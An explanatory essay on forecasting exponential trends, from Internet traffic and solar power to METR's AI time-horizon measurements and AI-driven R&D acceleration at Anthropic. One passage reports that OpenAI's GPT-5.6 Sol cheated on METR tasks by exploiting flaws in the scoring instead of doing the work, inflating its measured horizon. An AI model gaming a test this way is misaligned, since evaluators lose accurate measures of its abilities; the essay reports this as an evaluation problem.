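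*Growth of the Internet* (2001), by the AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, gives monthly traffic on US backbones, the network's long-distance trunk lines, for December of most years from 1990 to 2000. The doubling times in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Traffic per month, in terabytes | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1 to 16.3 | 16-fold | about 12 months |
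| 1994 to 1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | 92-fold | about 112 days |
| 1996 to 2000 | 1,500 to between 20,000 and 35,000 | 13- to 23-fold | 11 to 13 months |

The claim was nearly right in 1995 and 1996, when Web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the general public onto a network that had been used mostly by scientists and academics. That influx could happen only once, and by the time Inktomi published the 100-day figure, traffic had gone back to doubling about once a year, as it had before 1995.

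The burst also came when the records were worst. The figures up to 1994 come from a well-measured backbone funded by the National Science Foundation, while those from 1996 are estimates for all US backbones. After the government network closed in 1995, nobody published comparable data, and the Internet measurement group CAIDA estimated that it took five years for the true growth rate to become known. Some of the 92-fold rise may therefore come from the change in what was measured, though Coffman and Odlyzko think other backbones had carried little of the traffic before then. Network engineers also remember the surge, so there is less doubt that it happened than about how fast it was.

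Simple arithmetic would have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days. If it had kept doubling at that rate from December 1996, backbones would have carried about 37 million terabytes a month by December 2000, at least 1,000 times the measured amount. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, did a similar calculation starting from 1994, with traffic doubling every three months. At that rate, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people then had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second or less, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

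### Why so many people believed it

WorldCom later said that the 100-day figure referred to its network's capacity. People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. Odlyzko (2010) noted in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, that essentially all the company's claims from 1998 to 2000 seemed to be about capacity. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

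Network capacity was a poor measure of Internet traffic. On the link between the United States and the Swiss academic network, capacity grew 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, while traffic grew 88%. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third in the following days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) cites an interview in which WorldCom's John Sidgmore said the company's Internet revenue was about doubling each year while the bandwidth of its links was growing tenfold. Prices at its subsidiary UUNET had not fallen, so customers could hardly have been buying ten times as much.

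Many experienced engineers who had worked on large networks told Odlyzko in 2010 that they had thought the claim false by the late 1990s. They had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, or because the claim helped them get money for equipment. People at small, fast-growing companies tended to believe it because it matched their own experience. One recalled a thousandfold rise in traffic in two years. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year while the Internet's was doubling, so the company's share was doubling each year. But managers who believed the whole Internet was growing tenfold a year thought AT&T was losing market share.

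The claim also produced some of its own evidence. Traffic slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers couldn't supply equipment quickly enough. In 1997 and 1998 they caught up and capacity surged, which made explosive growth look more credible. The forecast changed what companies built but had little effect on what their customers did. Chip makers could fulfil Moore's law because they controlled the number of transistors on a chip, whereas network operators could add capacity but couldn't make people use it.

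### How much of the fibre glut was the forecast's fault?

Companies spent $35 billion on fibre-optic networks in two years, but only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Dreazen put the share in use in the United States at 2.7% in 2002. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-distance data carriers had gone bankrupt.

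The share of fibre in use exaggerates the glut, however. eWeek's *Study* reports a survey by the consulting firm TeleChoice that found 63% of routes between major US cities at or near capacity. Large network carriers, which would have welcomed this result, cooperated in the survey. But both findings can be true, because it makes sense for a company digging a trench to lay far more strands than it needs and add the expensive equipment later. A route can then be short of working capacity while most of its fibre is unused.

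Odlyzko thinks the myth "surely helped inflate" the bubble in optical networking stocks, which seems fair. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. But the Los Angeles Times (2002) also points to new technology that carried much more data. Cheap capital would probably have produced some overbuilding even with an accurate figure, since a yearly doubling was already extraordinary growth for a communications network.

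### Solar power and the cautious experts

Simple extrapolation predicted the growth of solar power much better than the experts did. World capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 23 in 2009, doubling about every two years. In its 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, projected that capacity would still be below 250 gigawatts in 2030. That implied a doubling time of more than six years. Actual capacity passed 250 gigawatts in 2016 and reached about 1,400 by the end of 2023.

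Continuing the two-year doubling from 2009 would have given a forecast of about 260 gigawatts for 2016, a little under the actual 300, and about 2,900 for 2023, twice the actual figure. The 2023 forecast would have been too high because the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.4 years on average. A smooth path to 250 gigawatts in 2030 passes through about 110 in 2023, less than a tenth of what was built, so its proportional error was far larger.

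Cost forecasts were wrong in the same direction. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the models that economists use to study energy and climate. On average, the projections showed costs falling 2.6% a year, and none showed them falling faster than 6%. Actual costs fell about 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would drop by roughly a quarter at the average projected rate and by about 80% at the actual rate. Methods that continued past trends performed much better.

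Solar power is famous partly because it kept growing, and extrapolation was far too optimistic for some other technologies, including nuclear power. Better evidence for using the trend as a starting point comes from Way and colleagues, who used methods that researchers had backtested on more than 50 technologies, with error ranges that build on work by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. Their cost forecasts depend on how much of each technology people install, so they don't show that growth in deployment will continue.

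Expert judgement made the solar forecasts worse because the modellers had mostly assumed limits, with little evidence that growth was about to slow. It was sensible to expect slower growth eventually, but solar supplied only about 0.1% of the world's electricity in 2009, so the market was nowhere near full. Many models still limited how quickly solar could expand or set a minimum cost, and actual costs then fell below some of these minimums. The chip engineers who foresaw the end of Moore's law, by contrast, could name the techniques that were running out.

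The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario shows what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced, and many later introduced stronger ones. The CDC defended its Ebola projection in much the same way. This defence is reasonable for any single edition but less convincing for a whole series. In edition after edition, the IEA started from a higher level of yearly installations than in the last and projected that they would stay roughly flat or grow slowly. Governments kept strengthening their policies and costs kept falling, yet many readers treated the central scenario as a forecast.

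### What a steady doubling can hide

A doubling time may stay constant only because an input keeps growing. Bloom and colleagues' baseline estimate is that semiconductor research doubled about every ten years. If companies had stopped increasing it while research productivity kept falling at the same rate, the doubling time of chip density would have risen from two years to four within about a decade. Forecasters could not have anticipated this from transistor counts alone and would have had to look at research budgets.

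The definition of Moore's law can change too. The Commerce Department's 1998 report described "computing power" as doubling every 18 months for 30 years, which is a million-fold increase. At Moore's doubling time of two years, the increase would be about 33,000-fold. People call both Moore's law, but the first concerns what a computer can do and the second how many transistors are on a chip. *Measuring Moore's Law* tracks the cost of making a transistor, which fell 20 to 30% a year and so halved every two to three years. Anyone who switches between these measures can claim that the law still holds after one of them has slowed.

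In solar power, growth partly feeds itself. Manufacturers learn as they build, and their costs have historically fallen by around 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, a pattern known as Wright's law. If x is cumulative capacity and c the cost, then

c = c0 · x^(−w), with w ≈ 0.32.

Lower costs lead people to install more. Suppose each 1% fall in cost raises yearly installations by about ε%. Yearly installations are then proportional to c^(−ε), and substituting for c gives

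x′ = r · x^(wε).

This is the generalised-growth model from the Ebola epidemic, with p equal to w times ε. Growth is exponential only if p is 1, which requires ε to be about 3.1. If ε is 2.5, p is 0.8 and the doubling time lengthens, as it did in the Ebola example.

The model leaves out subsidies, power grids and much else, but it shows why solar power could double steadily for years without anyone setting a target. It also shows that the doubling time can change, because it depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. That response should weaken in places that already have more solar power at midday than they can use, unless cheap batteries let them store it.

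## The length of tasks AI can complete: METR's time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit, so METR measures it in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa et al. (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019.

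Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times compared METR's chart of this trend to Moore's law, and that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development. Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been much shorter than seven months, and critics disagree with METR about what a doubling means.

### How METR measures a time horizon

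METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, which numbered 170 in the 2025 paper. Some take a person a few seconds, while others, such as research problems in machine learning, take eight hours or more. METR pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and records how long they take, typically over about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in its later collection of 228, and used an expert's value instead.

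Each AI model then gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. The time a model takes doesn't affect its score, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

METR next fits a curve for each model, which gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a human t minutes:

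ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t).

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for better models, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length t at which log2(t) = α/β. At p = 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the length at which log2(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

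Suppose β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

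The 80% horizon in this example is one hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio is similar for real models. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

As with any doubling time, the last step is to fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, using only models that were among the best when they came out. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth. The line fitted the 2025 data very well, with an R² of 0.98.

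METR measures task length by the time humans need because that time predicts well whether AI will succeed. In its summary of the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR suggests that this is because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR also acknowledges there that it is unclear how the trend corresponds to real-world effects.

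### Why there are several doubling times

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The doubling times below are from METR (2026), with 95% intervals where METR gave them. The yearly growth figures are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models included | Older set, 170 tasks | Newer set, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, newer set |
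|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the year the trend line starts than on which set of tasks is used. On the newer task set, it is less than half as long if the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. A single straight line from 2019 therefore no longer fits the recent models well, but a line from 2024 is based on few models, and METR gives no uncertainty interval for it.

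The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns, which helps explain why the figure barely changed. In the other rows, the doubling time fell by about a fifth because the newer tasks lowered the early horizons and raised the late ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, rose by 55%. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new doubling time measures something slightly different.

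METR also changed the software that runs the models. On the same older tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the horizon of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 9 minutes to 6. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the revisions, though two of the five models it compared scored significantly better in the old setup.

These revisions are a good reason not to mix figures from different versions. When the podcast AXRP released *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) in early January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month, METR had raised its estimate for the same model to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

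METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used TH2, a new set with longer tasks, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days estimated in January. The two estimates use different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026. The new estimate is much better evidence that the pace did not return to one doubling every seven months.

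### Testing the seven-month forecast

We can test the first doubling time against the models released afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. The forecasts in the table start from that figure and double it every 207 days.

| Model | Released | Forecast | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
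| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The forecast fell below the whole interval every time. By February 2026, after less than a year, it was too low by a factor of almost four. The 12-hour figure implies a doubling time of about 97 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the ends of its interval imply 57 and 149 days.

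Three things weaken this result a little. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the 12-hour figure in April, after the correction, but the figures for the other two models are from January. Lowering them by a fifth would still leave them well above the forecast. The starting point is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If it was actually 106 minutes, the forecast for February 2026 would have been 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, the three models' intervals are not independent, because the models attempted the same tasks.

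According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, METR's original report noted that horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at those rates gives between 5 and 14 hours for February 2026, a range that contains the actual estimate. The short series predicted better than the long one in this case, though forecasters had a sensible reason to prefer the long one, since six points can easily produce a spurious trend.

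METR's own staff were surprised as well. Early in 2026, when the best measured model could do tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 alone then covered more than half of the doublings needed to get from five to 24 hours.

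The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for its own time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, from 8 months to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend too. Over two years, the first estimate implies 8-fold growth and the second 34-fold. AISI uses different tasks from METR, so its results make it less likely that the acceleration is due to METR's choice of tasks. But the two organisations test many of the same models, and a bias common to both kinds of test would affect both sets of results.

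The acceleration most likely came from developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards its successes. This training helps most on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and that includes METR's tasks, which are scored automatically. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow so quickly. The figure of 3.6 months suggests the pace had not slowed by November 2026. The argument is still reasonable, since the doubling of chip density also depended on research that companies had to keep expanding.

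### When models reach the end of the test

To estimate how good a model is, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its 2025 set had only 14 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and its January 2026 set had 31. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty intervals around METR's estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

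Suppose, for simplicity, that the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours and that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier example. A model that completes seven of the ten has odds of 7 to 3 at 16 hours, which puts its 50% horizon at 37 hours. With eight successes the horizon is 64 hours, and with nine it is 144. If the model completes all ten, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. One lucky attempt can therefore add as much to the estimated horizon as several months of real progress.

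METR was in roughly this situation by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left the top of its interval at 66 hours. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

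A forecaster who plotted "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours would have concluded that progress was slowing. Japan's confirmed COVID-19 cases may have given a similar impression in early 2020, when there were too few tests to track the growth in infections. The opposite error is to treat the top of a very wide interval as a breakthrough.

A single time-horizon figure can mean little at this point. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting these attempts as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. There are arguments for both, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but might have done it honestly if the shortcut had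 not been there. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by the equivalent of about 17 months of progress. METR had already removed or changed some tasks in January because they were easy to exploit in this way. But newer models may find ways to exploit tasks that earlier models could not, and the amount of cheating can change from model to model, just as the reporting rate can change in an incident database.

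METR's remedy was the TH2 set and more open-ended tasks that have no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

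However, the models were improving at the first task, designing tests. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work that a computer can check.

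### Was growth already levelling off?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. METR had tried such a curve in its 2025 paper and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues, using data on models up to November 2025, put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

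This curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons around that date, on the older set of tasks, were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the ceiling would be roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. The forecast was wrong almost as soon as it appeared, because Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, already had a horizon of 4.8 hours on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

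Ge and colleagues wanted to show that predictions of continued exponential growth were fragile. They called such growth plausible and said they were not offering a forecast. But their fitting method made a plateau look better supported than it was. They minimised squared errors in the horizon in minutes, while METR uses its logarithm. In minutes, an error of 20 counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, as for GPT-5. So the few latest models determine nearly the whole curve, and over a few months almost any growth looks like a straight line. The sigmoid's average error is much smaller than that of METR's exponential, 27 against 340, partly because of this difference in fitting, and Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable.

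The later data count less clearly against their second model. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the "reasoning" that developers added from late 2024 by training models to work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues estimated that the basic models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. After that, the contribution of reasoning could at most double.

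If three technologies each double every year and their contributions to capability multiply, capability grows eightfold a year. When one stops improving, capability grows fourfold a year, and when a second stops, it only doubles. Exponential growth then continues only if new technologies arrive as old ones run out, as happened for decades with computer chips. METR's doubling time shortened after 2023, so on this view new improvements arrived faster than old ones faded. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in June. But a doubling time averages over many releases, so it could still hide a slowdown of only a few months.

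Better statistics probably could not have settled the matter in February, because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is nearly identical to an exponential. For the standard sigmoid, the shortfall from the exponential equals the share of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity at 25% of its ceiling is 25% below the exponential. Growth could therefore be only two doublings from its ceiling, and the shortfall would still be much smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. The January interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four. Moss (2026) similarly found that METR's data do not distinguish between several possible trajectories.

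METR's data could not exclude a plateau in early 2026 or growth faster than exponential. To choose between these possibilities, forecasters need evidence from outside the series, such as how much further developers can increase their spending.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI rises by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log2(t) in METR's formula with a flexible curve, the same for all models, that could take any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a human 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI models than one that takes 3.

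A model whose ability improves slightly can therefore cross this region. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the region in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 was above it by the end of 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Part of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may come from models crossing this easier region.

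The flat region can't explain the growth since February 2025, because every leading model since then has had a horizon above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. METR's researchers had also looked for this kind of curvature, but their attempt did not improve the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate flexible curve for each model and so had too little data for each.

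Other corrections usually affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR overestimated the length of every task by half, the doubling time would stay the same, just as it does when a database misses a constant share of incidents. In a November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, the doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons changed far more. Such corrections therefore matter little when forecasting how soon horizons will be ten times as long as now, but they do matter when forecasting how soon models will complete a month's work.

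An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, and most of their lengths are estimates. If METR had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 might be 6 hours instead of 12. The doubling time measured from GPT-4 in March 2023 would then rise from about 138 days to 159, and the doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would rise from 97 days to 134. The shorter window changes more because the lost doubling is a larger share of the doublings in it. Short windows were better at detecting the acceleration, but they are also the most vulnerable to errors in the newest and longest tasks.

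### Are the tasks realistic?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so artificial, and its measurements of how long humans take so poor, that the chart provides almost no information about the future of work. METR itself had listed the main ways its tasks differ from real jobs: they are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require the model to conserve a limited resource, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that only the model changes. METR also scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

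He is right that the headline horizon overstates what models could do in an ordinary job. But this doesn't settle how fast they were improving, and METR replied in the 2025 paper that performance had improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. More recent data from working researchers also shows a large gap between benchmark performance and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on such work is falling further behind the benchmark.

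Witkin also objects that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, have published solutions that may have been in the models' training data. Memorised answers would raise the horizons. They would also shorten the doubling time if newer models had memorised more of them, but nobody has shown how large this effect is.

Witkin's criticism of the human timings is partly convincing. METR found its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had only 286 successful timings for the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, about three per task. With so few timings, the estimated length of any one task could easily be wrong by a large factor. Witkin adds that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than everyone else, so the pay's overall effect on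 the times is unclear. Random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out over a large set, so they matter most for the long tasks, because there are few of them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and notes that the chart covers only software. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. This is expected if β is the same for all models, because the formula then makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian found that a common β predicts success better than METR's separate values on all but one of their 12 measures. Horizons at 95% or 99% would be more useful to many employers, but a flaw in even a few tasks would distort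 them badly.

### What "5,000 times more capable" would mean

Growth in time horizons has led to the claim that AI will be "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 by 2030. That figure matches the increase in task length given by the original seven-month trend. A 5,000-fold increase is 12.3 doublings, which at 207 days each take almost exactly seven years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to March 2030.

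GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The forecast therefore means that in 2030 a model will have an even chance of completing a software task that would take a person two months. That would be a very important change, but the increase is in the length of tasks and doesn't make the model 5,000 times better at anything in particular. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was already 180 times GPT-4's in February 2026.

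How much the model of 2030 improves on GPT-4 also depends on the length of the task. GPT-4 succeeds on half of four-minute tasks, so no later model can more than double its success rate on them. On eight-week tasks, if the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, GPT-4 would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts and the model of 2030 once in two, which is about 2,500 times as often.

Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that this problem affects every measure of AI progress. Saying how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. In the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found, for example, a tenfold increase in the horizon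 represents a much smaller gain in ability than it does elsewhere.

The same AI progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on it correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, if the index rises by the same number of points every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

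Lewis's argument is strong against claims like "5,000 times more capable" and against most claims that AI as a whole is speeding up or slowing down. It is weaker against a forecast of the time horizon itself. Hours of human work are a real unit, and METR can measure whether a model completes half of a given set of 16-hour tasks, provided it has enough such tasks and knows how long they take people.

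## Progress measured inside AI companies

METR's time horizons mostly describe models that companies have released, on tasks that a program can score. The companies also have results for unreleased models and records of what their staff ask AI agents to do. Two large sets of such evidence appeared in November 2026: METR's study of Anthropic and OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks. Anthropic seemed to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks that would take a person more than two hours.

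### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on headcount, staff surveys, code and the computing used to train models. METR also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

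The main finding was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

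A faster rise in the index means a shorter doubling time, under the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. In the table, the index is assumed to have been rising by 14 points a year.

| Acceleration | Points per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| 1.1 times | 15.4 | 3.9 months | 8-fold |
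| 1.4 times | 19.6 | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
| 1.9 times | 26.6 | 2.3 months | 40-fold |
| 2.9 times | 40.6 | 1.5 months | 280-fold |

These rates are only illustrations, because the rule of thumb comes from models whose horizons METR could still measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted index points in a similar way and estimated a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's tasks could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

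Every acceleration in the table comes from one of METR's own analyses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, so that part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would probably make Anthropic's own series the better guide.

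The result also depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blog thezvi points out that without these models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate. A forecaster who mistook such a jump for a new growth rate would repeat the error of those who extrapolated Internet traffic from 1995 and 1996.

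METR lists other reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

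Outsiders can't settle much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but says that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

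Even so, METR had little reason to exaggerate. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

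### How much of it was due to AI?

METR's rough guess is that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. For example, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen only 20% without AI assistance. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Part of the argument is by elimination. As with computer chips, improvements tend to get harder to find, so a company that doubles its pace must have greatly increased some research input. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's use of AI had grown enormously, and staff told METR that AI helped them mostly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own.

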